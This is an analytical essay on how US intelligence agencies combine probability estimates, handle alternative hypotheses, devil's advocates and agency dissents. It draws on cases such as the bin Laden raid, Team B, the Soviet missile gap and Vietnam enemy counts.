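In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers disagreed about how likely it was that bin Laden was in the compound in Abbottabad. The leader of the CIA team hunting him put the chance at 95 percent. Most people in one meeting said around 80, CIA deputy director Michael Morell said 60, and some went as low as 30 or 40. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

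Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president should have received one number. If estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent are equally credible, that number would be their average, 69 percent. They would give less weight to less credible estimates, such as the lowest one, which came from a team ordered to be skeptical. They want analysts to do this weighting because the president knows less about the evidence and often less about the people who made the estimates.

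They say Obama settled on odds of about 50/50, which would mean he gave the low estimates too much weight. Kay rejects this reading of Obama's remark in *The Point Of Probabilities*, arguing that Obama recognized he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, and found that the probabilities disguised this. Both readings are consistent with Obama's frustration with the numbers, and the outcome of the raid can't show which is right.

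Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbor. One learns of secret arms imports and raises her estimate to 30 percent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent, but if they shared what they knew, both should raise their estimates further. The arms imports multiplied the odds of an attack by about 8 and the exercises by about 13, so if the two clues are independent, together they raise a 5 percent chance to about 84 percent.

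### Five agencies and one precaution

Suppose five agencies with the same evidence estimate the chance of a disaster at 10, 10, 15, 85 and 90 percent. The mean is 42 percent, which is "unlikely" on the ICD 203 scale, and the median is 15 percent, which is "very unlikely". No agency's estimate is near the mean, because three agencies think the disaster very unlikely and two think it very likely.

Suppose the disaster would cost 100, and a precaution costing 30 would prevent it entirely. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above 30 percent. An official who uses the mean would buy it, but one who uses the median would not. An official told only that the disaster is "unlikely" couldn't tell whether to buy it, because the word covers both 21 and 44 percent.

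If the agencies are equally credible, the mean is the right figure for a decision today. But the official may be able to pay for a test that shows which group is right. The test has a 60 percent chance of favoring the three agencies with low estimates, which average about 12 percent. The official would then skip the precaution and face an expected loss of 11.7. The test has a 40 percent chance of favoring the other two, and the official would then pay 30 for the precaution. The average cost is 0.6 × 11.7 + 0.4 × 30, or about 19.

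| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 42 |
| Take the precaution now | 30 |
| Test first, then decide | 19, plus the price of the test |

The test is therefore worth up to 11, if the result comes in time to act on. If all five agencies had said 42 percent, the mean would be the same, but the test would have no dispute to settle. An official who saw only the mean could not tell the two situations apart.

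Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposal handles this case well. They would add a statement of responsiveness to the average, which would give an official everything needed for this decision. An analyst might write, "42 percent now, with a 60 percent chance of falling to about 12 percent after the test and a 40 percent chance of rising to about 88 percent."

But the combined figure depends on the weights someone chooses. If the official had good reason to give the three agencies with low estimates 80 percent of the weight, the expected cost of doing nothing would drop to 27, and the precaution would no longer be worth buying without a test, though the test would still be worth about 11. An official who receives only the combined figure can't redo the calculation with different weights, so it is safer to print the agencies' own numbers as well.

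The example also assumes those numbers are accurate. If the agencies are as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's study, the true chances might be closer to 25 percent under the low group's view and 75 percent under the high group's. Either test result would then shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 3.

### What a list of positions leaves out

A list of agencies and percentages doesn't show which agencies know the subject. On the origins of COVID-19, a reader would want to know which agencies employed virologists and which relied mainly on intercepted messages or informants. The 2021 assessment attributed the disagreement largely to the different weight that agencies gave to intelligence reports and scientific papers, but the reader can't tell which agencies gave more weight to which. Nor can the reader tell how independently the four agencies that favored an animal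 origin reached their views, which matters for the same reason as it did with Iraq's tubes.

"Low confidence" is the least helpful entry for someone who has to act, because it could mean that the evidence is poor, the analysts disagree, or next month's answer may be different, and each of these calls for a different response. The 2021 assessment was more helpful in describing what would change the agencies' minds, such as details of the earliest cases or proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus. It added that getting this information would probably require China's cooperation, which China was likely to resist. An official considering stricter laboratory safety rules could tell from this that there was little point in waiting for a firmer answer.

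## Alternatives that analysts must consider, and opponents appointed to argue

The agencies that disagreed about the origins of COVID-19 each reported what they believed. Analysts also have to describe alternative hypotheses, which are explanations and outcomes they think are wrong. This helps analysts check whether their evidence would fit another answer equally well, and shows readers what else might be true.

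An agency writes a dissent in its own words and puts its name to it. An alternative hypothesis can look similar because it also gives the reader something other than the main judgment, but the analysts who wrote that judgment usually write the alternative as well, and nobody has to believe it.

### An alternative without a dissent, and a dissent without an alternative

The 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had chemical weapons, and no agency dissented from this in the Key Judgments. Even without a dissent, the analysts could have added a paragraph on an alternative hypothesis, which turned out to be correct, that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991 and was behaving suspiciously for some other reason.

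Suppose INR had objected only that the evidence was too thin to show that Iraq had chemical weapons. It would have dissented without proposing an alternative hypothesis. Its actual dissent on the nuclear program was much like this.

Readers can be badly misled if they mistake a dissent for an alternative hypothesis. The CIA's August 2002 paper mentioned other uses for Iraq's aluminum tubes only as possibilities the agency had considered, so a reader would not have guessed that the Department of Energy's experts thought one of them was the real use.

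Disagreement can also be assigned, as when a devil's advocate argues against a judgment because it is their job.

| Kind of disagreement | Who argues for it | Does anyone believe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent | An agency, under its own name | Yes, at least officially |
| Alternative hypothesis | Usually the analysts who wrote the main judgment | Not necessarily |
| Assigned disagreement | A person or team appointed to argue | Not necessarily |

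### What Congress required in 2004

After the failures over September 11 and Iraq, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. Section 1017 gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to put someone in charge of ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", "as appropriate". The act also uses the common name "red-team analysis", a term for work by a group that attacks a plan or conclusion from the outside.

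Section 1019 required the director to make someone responsible for the integrity of analysis. This official may supervise analysis in general but may not help produce any particular paper. The official regularly reviews finished papers, checking among other things whether they include alternative analyses where appropriate. Section 1020 also required the director to name someone to whom analysts in the director's office could bring complaints about bias or political pressure.

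The same act requires the Council to include in every estimate any "alternative views" the agencies hold, meaning real disagreements. "Alternative analysis", which is easy to confuse with this, is a way of testing a conclusion. It applies to intelligence papers of all kinds, but the agencies have some freedom to decide when it is appropriate. An estimate could analyze alternatives carefully and still break the law by leaving out INR's dissent.

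### From the 2007 directive to the current one

The director's office turned these provisions into standards in ICD 203, whose first version dates from June 21, 2007. Its standard on alternatives, quoted in Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), required analysts to include alternative analysis "where appropriate" and, as far as possible, to use structured analytic techniques. These are set procedures for organizing evidence and testing assumptions. Marchio evaluated papers for the director's office and led a rewrite of the directive in 2014.

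The new version took effect on January 2, 2015. The standard is now called "Incorporates analysis of alternatives", and it no longer mentions structured techniques. Analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses by whatever method they like. This is better for readers, because an analyst can use a structured technique and still publish a paper that mentions only one possibility.

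ODNI has amended the directive at least twice since then without changing the standard on alternatives. One amendment made the official who hears analysts' complaints more independent. Its printed date, January 21, 2022, must be wrong, because the text cites a memorandum signed in August of that year. The other amendment requires annual training on the standards. ODNI's published copy gives no date for this amendment, but it implements a law of December 23, 2022, so it is probably from 2023 or later.

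### What the standard requires

ICD 203 defines the analysis of alternatives as the systematic evaluation of differing hypotheses about what caused an event, what may happen soon, or what could happen later. This analysis is especially important when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences.

A paper should discuss matters such as the assumptions behind an alternative, its likelihood, and what it would mean for American interests. It should also list indicators, which are observable facts that would make the alternative more or less likely. For Iraq's chemical weapons, a paragraph that met the standard might have covered these points:

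- **Hypothesis:** Iraq destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 but wants its neighbors to think it may still have some.
- **Assumption:** Saddam Hussein fears Iran more than he fears an American attack.
- **Likelihood:** Unlikely.
- **Implication:** An invasion would find no stockpile.
- **Indicator:** Inspectors make surprise visits to the most suspicious sites and find nothing.

The indicator would have been the most useful part because UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and officials could have compared the results with the estimate before the war. Indicators are also the part most often missing from a bare dissent. In its two paragraphs in the Key Judgments, INR explained why the evidence was inadequate but did not say what new evidence would have been enough.

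The directive covers disagreement between agencies separately, in the last sentence of the standard on explaining changes in judgments. "Significant differences in analytic judgment", such as those between two agencies, "should be fully considered and brought to the attention of customers", meaning the officials who read the papers.

This is an odd place for such an important rule. A change of mind and a disagreement both involve two judgments that don't match, but an agency can still disagree with all the others after holding the same view for years. The rule is also less detailed than the standard on alternatives. Analysts could meet it by writing only "some agencies disagree", without naming the agencies, explaining their reasons or listing the indicators that would settle the matter.

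Still, the rule covers every kind of analytic paper, while the statute requires alternative views only in estimates. If the rule had applied in August 2002, the CIA's paper on the tubes would have violated it.

Some critics think that the standards are too basic to improve analysis much, and that evaluators use them to measure an outdated, production-line kind of work. But the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters of the standards and many of their critics agree they are better than what came before. It says the standards raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling", and describes them as necessary but not sufficient for good analysis.

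### How evaluators rate the papers

According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the director's office checks compliance by evaluating hundreds of finished papers from all the agencies, and it interviews senior customers. Each agency must also evaluate its own work.

The evaluators follow a 26-page rating scale that does not appear to be public. Tim van Gelder, whose research group has used it in experiments, describes it in a detailed critique. For eight of the nine standards of analytic craft, a rater scores the paper as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) and adds written comments. The remaining standard, on accurate judgments, is rated "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of with a number. These levels seem to describe how firm a paper's judgments are, not whether they turned out to be right. Two raters agree on a score for each paper, and a third checks it.

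The first requirement of such a scale is that different raters give similar scores. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having fifteen people rate 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using criteria based on ICD 203. The raters had been trained and had practiced scoring together, but any one person's ratings still had poor reliability. Combined ratings were much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters.

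Averaging ratings makes them more reliable because raters' individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rater's reliability is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard formula for the reliability of the average of k independent raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A single rater with a reliability of 0.4 is not much use, but the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.67.

The director's office also uses three raters, which is encouraging. But two of them discuss the paper before agreeing on a score, and the third starts from that score. If the first rater persuades the second, the result may be little better than one person's opinion. Van Gelder is cautiously optimistic about the official process but points out that outsiders don't know how reliable it is with real papers.

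Raters can also agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Some participants in the experiment said afterward that the scale encouraged "box-ticking", in which a tired rater looks for signs that a paper follows a standard without asking how well it does so.

The standard on alternatives is especially vulnerable to this. To rate a paper against it properly, a rater has to work out which alternatives are plausible, what they assume and how likely they are, then compare the results with the paper. Van Gelder notes that this can be as much work as writing the paper. Checking that a paragraph on alternatives exists is far easier. An analyst who knows this can propose a weak alternative, dismiss it in two sentences and probably get a reasonable score.

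Van Gelder also points out that the standards overlap. Much of intelligence analysis consists of finding the best explanation for the evidence, which requires comparing explanations, so a paper that ignores a good alternative also fails the standard on logical argument. The scale does not specify whether to add up the scores, but if a manager does, a paper with a zero for alternatives and full marks for everything else gets 21 points out of 24.

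In another of the group's studies, ratings based on the official scale broadly agreed with those of the group's own experts, who had judged the same work by a different method. This modestly supports the scale, since there is no independent measure of quality to compare it with.

Congress now has less information about the results of reviews of finished papers. Until December 2025, the law required the director to brief the intelligence committees on them every year. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* shows that Congress repealed this requirement and added an annual survey of intelligence officers about objectivity. Until late 2027, the director must also report each year on analysts' complaints under ICD 203. The survey and complaints may reveal political pressure, but they are less likely to show whether papers discuss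 alternatives well, because an analyst who never thought of an alternative won't complain that it is missing.

### Devil's advocates after the 1973 war

The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in the late sixteenth century to argue against making a candidate a saint. American intelligence officials became interested in the idea after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel and the agencies failed to give a clear warning. Analysts had misinterpreted the available facts. William Colby, who had become director a month earlier, told Henry Kissinger that the agencies had to build in "an automatic challenge" to the consensus.

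Marchio traces what happened next through declassified memos. In December 1973 Colby's staff proposed a "challenge mechanism" and predicted that everyone would want one but quarrel about the details. Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for managing the intelligence community, tried the idea in January by having one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts.

Graham then suggested three ways to make the role permanent. The officer in charge of an estimate could appoint someone to search earlier papers for weaknesses. Where agencies already disagreed, the dissenters could fill the role. For estimates that passed unanimously year after year, the advocate could write an "artificial" dissent, clearly labeled, in an annex.

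The label is a good idea, because without it a reader might think an agency held the view. Graham's proposal also put the advocate where one was most needed, because an estimate that already has a strong dissent has less need of an appointed critic than one that nobody has questioned for years.

Most of the officials who would have had to work with an advocate disliked the plan. Colby's staff interviewed current and former managers and published the results in November 1974. The managers thought analysts and their supervisors should challenge each other while they were drafting, before anyone became attached to a text. They also thought an advocate would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew the advocate was playing a role. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that the agencies had no reason to think was correct.

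Some of this was self-protection. The study noted that the versions of the plan that managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have any effect. But the question about policymakers is serious. An official can ask a dissenting agency for its evidence and consider how much it knows, whereas an artificial dissent shows only that someone was able to construct an argument, which a clever person can do against almost anything.

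Richard Shryock, who ran the office that produced the study, had a better idea of the advocate's role. He thought the advocate should remind analysts of things they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, rather than present dissents to customers. The advocate needed a fresh perspective more than deep knowledge of the subject. The analysts could change the estimate if they found a challenge convincing, and readers would never have to deal with the challenges they rejected.

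In February 1975 Graham's successor, Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would follow the paper from beginning to end and seek out the views of real dissenters. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal.

Reviewers and agencies returned several times to the idea of appointing someone to argue the opposing case. A 1977 study of estimates described one case in which a devil's advocate had been "very useful", but advised limiting the method to important questions with substantial uncertainty. In 1982 a panel of senior reviewers called the method's record mixed and recommended trying it on one or two subjects. Days after the September 11 attacks, the director of central intelligence had the CIA create a Red Cell,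 a small unit whose papers were meant to provoke thought rather than give the agency's authoritative view. The Defense Intelligence Agency appointed its own devil's advocate.

It is hard to tell how much any of this improved the estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency created its post after September 11, but it still accepted the CIA's analysis of the tubes in 2002. Israel had a devil's advocate office by the 1980s, and its intelligence services apparently still failed to anticipate the Hamas attack of October 2023. These cases show that advocates don't prevent every mistake, but they can't show whether advocates prevent some, because a prevented mistake leaves little trace.

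Marchio suggests that AI programs could now take on part of the role, particularly for unlikely events with grave consequences. A program could generate alternatives with little effort and would have no career to protect. But its arguments would be artificial in the same way as an appointed officer's, and analysts would still have to decide which ones deserved an answer.

### Team B

The best-known case of assigned disagreement began in August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, asked for a second analysis of Soviet strategic forces to compete with the official estimate. The board believed the estimates understated the threat. Colby put the request off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976.

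The analysts who were already working on that year's estimate became Team A. Bush and a committee of the board chose three outside groups, together called Team B, to study Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Team B used the same information as Team A.

The groups on air defenses and missile accuracy worked constructively with the analysts and attracted no publicity, but the group on objectives became notorious. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led it, and its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran official, and Graham, who had since retired as director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Several were well-known critics of arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

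Pulcini's *Breaking the ONE* summarizes Team B's report of December 1976. The team claimed that the Soviet Union was already ahead in many areas, including the number and accuracy of its long-range missiles, and would soon match the United States overall. It also claimed that the Soviets were seeking a first-strike capability, which the State Department had called highly unlikely in its 1969 dissent. The team went beyond its instructions and attacked the way the agencies wrote estimates, arguing that analysts relied too much on "hard" data about weapons and paid too little attention to what the Soviets intended to do with them.

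The criticism of method was reasonable up to a point. A count of missiles doesn't reveal what a government wants. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, praised the group's insights, and the agencies later considered giving more weight to "soft" evidence such as Soviet doctrine. But soft evidence is easier to interpret to fit one's own opinions, and the board had helped choose people whose opinions were known. Someone leaked the report, and opponents of the arms talks used it to argue against them. A Senate committee's study in 1977 confirmed many of the doubts about the exercise, which nobody repeated.

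The other two groups are evidence that competitive analysis can work, though Team B is often used as an argument against it in general. Their questions were narrower and more technical than Team B's. Two teams that disagree about a missile's accuracy can compare their calculations and find the step where they differ, which is much harder to do when the dispute is about what Soviet leaders wanted.

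Unlike an ordinary devil's advocate, many members of Pipes's group believed what they argued. This gave them a reason to make the best case they could, but they were chosen partly for their views, so they weren't a fair sample of expert opinion. An agency's dissent isn't a random sample either, but INR and the Department of Energy had a place in the discussion of Iraq before anyone knew what they would conclude.

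In 2005 the WMD Commission sensibly wanted the agencies to set up formal contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but it added that these groups must not always argue that a threat is worse than the agencies believe. In 1976, by contrast, nobody appointed a team to argue that the Soviet Union was weaker than it looked.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

An analyst can also test alternatives alone. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the best-known procedure for this, called analysis of competing hypotheses. It is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and trust evidence for what one already believes.

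The analyst first lists all the reasonable hypotheses and all the important evidence, then draws up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. The analyst takes one row at a time and marks whether that evidence is consistent with each hypothesis, setting aside evidence that fits them all because it can't help choose between them. The most likely hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favor. Finally, the analyst checks whether the result depends on one or two doubtful items, and lists indicators to watch for.

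Part of such a table for Iraq's aluminum tubes might look like this:

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The alloy is very strong | Consistent | Consistent |
| The tubes have exactly the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| The tolerances are tighter than those of known rockets | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Iraq is not buying the other parts that centrifuges need | Inconsistent | Consistent |

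The first row shows the method's strength. The CIA treated the alloy as evidence for centrifuges, but a strong alloy suits both centrifuges and rockets, so an analyst using the method would set it aside. Of the remaining evidence, two items count against centrifuges and one against rockets.

The method has two serious weaknesses, though. First, the result depends on which evidence the analyst lists. The CIA's own comparison left out the dimensions of the rocket, and without that row and the one on missing parts, the table would favor centrifuges. Second, the method doesn't stop analysts from filling in the table with the assumptions it was supposed to test. For example, an analyst who regards the rocket explanation as a cover story can mark the matching dimensions as consistent with both uses.

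Counting inconsistencies also ignores how strong each one is. Suppose an exact match with the rocket is 50 times more likely if Iraq wants rockets, while the tight tolerances are 5 times more likely if it wants centrifuges. If the two clues are independent, together they favor rockets by 10 to 1, but in the table they cancel out.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to solve a problem with or without it. The problem had a correct answer, expressed as probabilities, so the researchers could measure errors. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the researchers found signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate.

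This result is disappointing for a technique that agencies have taught for years. But it comes from one small experiment with an artificial problem, so the method may still help with months of real evidence, or when a group uses the table to find where its members disagree. The result does support the 2015 decision to require alternatives without requiring any particular technique.

### Role-players and sincere dissenters

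The managers who complained in 1974 that a devil's advocate would be artificial had no experiments to support them, but psychologists have since tested the idea. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared groups in which one person sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent led to more and better ideas than any of the three versions of devil's advocate they tested.

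In related work published the same year, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. One possible reason is that people have to ask why an apparently sensible person sincerely disagrees with them, but they know a role-player was assigned to disagree, so they can treat the argument as an exercise to be won.

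The participants in these laboratory discussions had much less at stake than analysts do. The experiments measured what people thought and proposed during a discussion, not whether a government official makes better decisions after reading a dissent. They also provide no evidence that a devil's advocate is worse than no opposition, which is often the actual alternative.

George Ball's treatment fits the same pattern. As under secretary of state, Ball argued against escalating the war in Vietnam, and President Johnson's circle came to think of him as the devil's advocate. According to Marchio, senior officials repeatedly dismissed his arguments. In 1974 a former CIA manager said that someone might play the role once, as Ball had, but that it would not work in general. But Ball believed what he argued, and his case suggests that calling sincere dissenters devil's advocates can make them easier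 to ignore.

### When no agency disagrees

A required alternative is most valuable when there is no dissent. In 2002 no agency was in a good position to dispute Curveball's story about mobile biological weapons factories, but analysts could have asked what they would believe if it were false. They would have had to admit they had very little other evidence for the factories, and readers could have seen how much the judgment depended on one man.

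But an alternative can't replace an actual dissent. If every estimate must discuss an alternative, readers can't infer from its presence whether the main judgment is wrong, because the alternative would be there either way. They can learn only from the arguments for it, which are usually written by people who reject it. A dissent also shows that an agency with access to the evidence was not convinced.

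Wilson's forgotten 1975 proposal would have combined the two, with a devil's advocate who looked for real dissenters as well as arguing a case. According to Carlin, agencies often have doubts but keep quiet and hope that INR will speak up. An appointed officer who privately asked each agency about its doubts, then pressed it to include them in the estimate, might produce more useful disagreement than one who had to invent objections.

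## How much weight a recorded dissent deserves

Even if sincere dissenters improve a discussion, it doesn't follow that dissents are usually right, or that officials make better decisions after reading them. The case for printing dissents rests on four premises:

- Dissenters know or notice something that the main judgment omits.
- They write what they believe, whether or not it suits their agency.
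- Readers can make use of the disagreement.
- What readers gain is worth more than the clarity they lose.

The dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the usual evidence that dissenters know something the majority doesn't, are a biased sample because people remember them for being largely right. The dispute over Soviet missiles around 1960 is a fairer test, because military services dissented from the same text in opposite directions and could not all be right.

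### Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, soon boasted of mass production. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor.

The agencies had little evidence either way. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an estimate of August 1960, they admitted having no direct evidence of the rate of production and said they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They outlined three possible Soviet programs, and each agency head chose the one he found most realistic. The Air Force chose the largest, the Army and Navy the smallest, and the director the middle one. INR expected a program between the director's choice and the Air Force's.

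The *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the 1960 forecasts for the following year. Two later estimates, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), show how the positions changed. The figures are numbers of launchers:

| Date in question | Estimate of | Main text | Army and Navy | Air Force |
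|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Mid-1961 | June 1961 | 50–100 | A few at most | At least 120 |
| Mid-1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 (in September) | No dissent | About 50 |
| Mid-1963 | August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| Mid-1963 | June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | About 550 |
| Mid-1963 | September 1961 | 75–125 | No dissent | About 250 |

The agencies later learned that the Soviets had deployed only four launchers for their first intercontinental missile, all at one complex. With newer missiles, the Soviets had 105 to 120 launchers in the field by October 1963, according to that month's estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The Air Force thought they had 145 to 160.

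Of the ten dissenting forecasts in the table, the four from the Army and Navy were closer to the truth than the main text, and the six from the Air Force were further away. INR, which would be right about Iraq's tubes four decades later, was wrong in June 1961, when it dissented because it thought the main text's figures were too low.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the episode, points out that all the 1960 forecasts were too high. Anyone who took the dissents as the limits of what was possible would have expected between 200 and 700 launchers in mid-1963. The average of the three forecasts, 433, was about four times the actual number. Dissents show how far experts disagree, but the experts can all be wrong in the same direction. Here they all overestimated how widely the Soviets would deploy their first missile, which was powerful but too cumbersome for large-scale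 use.

A reader in 1960 might still have preferred the Army's dissent because new photographs could test its argument much more easily than the Air Force's. The Army argued that much of the direct evidence consisted of "negative indications", meaning that the agencies had looked for signs of deployment and found none. It thought that dismissing this evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force argued mainly from its belief that the Soviets wanted military superiority.

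But failing to find missiles is weak evidence that there are none unless the search was thorough. Suppose the Soviets had ten launch complexes scattered at random across the likely area. If photographs covered 10 percent of it, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they covered half, the chance would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The first successful American spy satellite flew in August 1960, the month of the estimate. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely and could identify only five confirmed or possible complexes, which made the Army's argument far stronger than it had been a year earlier.

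The Air Force responded to the new evidence by cutting its figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50, but it still dissented.

The Air Force's high dissent did better on the next forecast. In October 1963 the main text predicted 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1969, while the Navy expected about 400 and the Air Force expected 600 to 1,000. The Soviets built more than most agencies predicted. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* explains that estimates in the 1960s were too low by about as many launchers as earlier ones had been too high. A reader who had learned from 1961 to trust the Navy and ignore the Air Force would have made the wrong choice.

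If an agency always errs in the same direction, its record is a weak guide to how much weight its dissents deserve. The Air Force kept predicting more Soviet missiles than the main text did, so it was bound to look good whenever the Soviets built more than the main text predicted.

### Enemy numbers in Vietnam

Readers of the missile estimates could at least compare the competing numbers. In 1967 the agencies disagreed just as seriously about the size of enemy forces in South Vietnam, but they settled the dispute by bargaining before they published the estimate.

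The official figures came from the US military command in Saigon. In mid-1966 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, began work that was a major factor in the disagreement, according to a later CIA memorandum. In May 1967 a CIA paper, *The Vietnam Situation*, judged that the Viet Cong's paramilitary and political organization was probably "far larger" than the official statistics showed. An interim estimate, *SNIE 14.3 1 67* (1967), avoided the problem by giving no numbers for guerrillas, self-defense forces, political cadres or administrative units; according to a footnote, the agencies were still working out new ones.

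George Carver, the CIA director's special assistant for Vietnam, went to Saigon to negotiate. The CIA's official history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, quotes a cable in which he complained that the command was stonewalling. He had concluded that its commander, General William Westmoreland, had given an instruction "tantamount to direct order" that the total must not exceed 300,000, apparently because a higher number would bring unacceptable criticism from the press.

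The CIA eventually gave way. Its final estimate, issued on November 13, 1967, left some groups out of the military total because they were "not offensive military forces". According to the same passage, though, some of their members were among the enemy's military losses.

A war of attrition looks more successful than it is when people are counted among the enemy's losses but not in its total strength. Suppose the enemy has 350,000 fighters, but the official total includes only 250,000 of them. If the enemy loses 60,000 from the two groups combined, the true loss is 17 percent, but dividing by the official total gives 24 percent.

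The dispute was partly about definitions, and the command had a reasonable argument. A part-time village defender is not equivalent to a regular soldier, and a general planning a battle may not want to count them together. But the estimate could have printed both totals and explained what each included.

The CIA could not add a dissenting footnote of its own at the time, but its director, Richard Helms, could have kept his analysts' higher figure in the main text and let the military agencies dissent.

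In late January 1968, Communist forces attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, which forced President Johnson's administration to reexamine its policies. The offensive doesn't show which count was more accurate, because its scale depended on how many fighters the enemy chose to commit. In May, Adams filed a formal complaint with the CIA's inspector general, and he eventually accused officials of fabricating estimates.

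The Vietnam case supports recording disagreement even if we can't establish who was right. A reader who saw both totals could have asked why they differed, but the published estimate gave no reason to ask.

### Nobody seems to have kept score

Two famous disputes can't show how often dissents are right. Finding out would require comparing many dissents with the judgments they opposed, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Even the accuracy of the main judgments is hard to measure.

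In the spring of 1956 the agency heads ordered Sherman Kent's office to look back at old estimates and judge how good they had been. Over almost three years the staff wrote "validity studies" of about a hundred estimates. They could check economic growth or the date when a new weapon entered service, but they had trouble with less tangible subjects. Often they could compare an old estimate only with a newer one. Kent was relieved when the agency heads let the project lapse.

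Abbot Smith, one of Kent's colleagues, also tried to calculate an accuracy score and gave up. In *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), he says that twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to be worth counting. He compares a score based on them to the batting average of a major league team that plays against amateurs. Many others predicted what would happen if the United States did something it never did. He did not score the dissents either.

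Smith did check a few forecasts of when new Soviet weapons would appear, choosing ones he thought everyone would consider important. He concluded that the estimates had predicted every important new system for fifteen or twenty years, though they often gave the wrong date, usually too early. His list of forecasts is useful but hardly neutral, since he was answering a senator who had accused the agencies of underestimating the Soviets.

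More systematic evidence comes from Canada, where David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts in intelligence reports with what happened (*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, 2014). The forecasts distinguished very well between events that occurred and events that did not. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy. The officials in Friedman's study were overconfident, so good calibration in one group is little evidence of good calibration in another.

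These results are encouraging, but they cover forecasts in general. Agencies are more likely to dissent on difficult questions, where the main judgment is probably less accurate than average. Even if 95 percent of an estimate's judgments were correct, half of those that drew a dissent could still be wrong.

The agencies could test how much weight a dissent deserves by pairing every dissent in a long series of estimates with the judgment it opposed, then asking people who did not know which was which to decide which came closer to the facts. They would have to include forgotten dissents as well as famous ones, and avoid counting repeated arguments as new evidence. The ten missile forecasts come from only two rival views of one program, so they are much weaker evidence than ten separate cases would be.

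### Agencies with something to gain

Kent thought some dissents served the dissenting agency's budget, and the missile dispute supports him. Bird and Bird note that the worst exaggerations of Soviet strength came from the Air Force, the service likely to benefit from them.

But the Army and Navy also had a stake in the estimate, because they competed with the Air Force for money and a lower estimate of the Soviet force weakened the Air Force's claim. Their dissent served their interests, but it was also more accurate. A motive is a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

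An agency's stake in the answer can change how much a reader learns from its dissent. Suppose the Air Force predicts more missiles than the main text in 90 percent of the cases where the true number is higher, and in 60 percent of the cases where it isn't. Its dissent then multiplies the odds that the number is higher by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a reader who starts at even odds should move only to a probability of 60 percent. An agency with nothing to gain might make the same dissent in 50 percent of the first kind of case and 10 percent of the second. Its dissent would multiply the odds by 5 and raise the probability to 83 percent.

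With the same numbers, the interested agency's silence is very informative. The Air Force would stay silent in 10 percent of cases where the true number is higher and 40 percent of cases where it isn't, so its silence would cut the probability of a higher number from 50 percent to 20 percent. Readers should notice when an agency that usually warns of a larger threat accepts the main text.

A dissent deserves more weight when it goes against the agency's own interest, because that interest can't explain it. This would have been true if the Air Force had argued in 1960 that the Soviets had almost no missiles. Readers should also consider whose interests the main text serves. In 1967 the military command was the interested party, and its preferred total became the official one.

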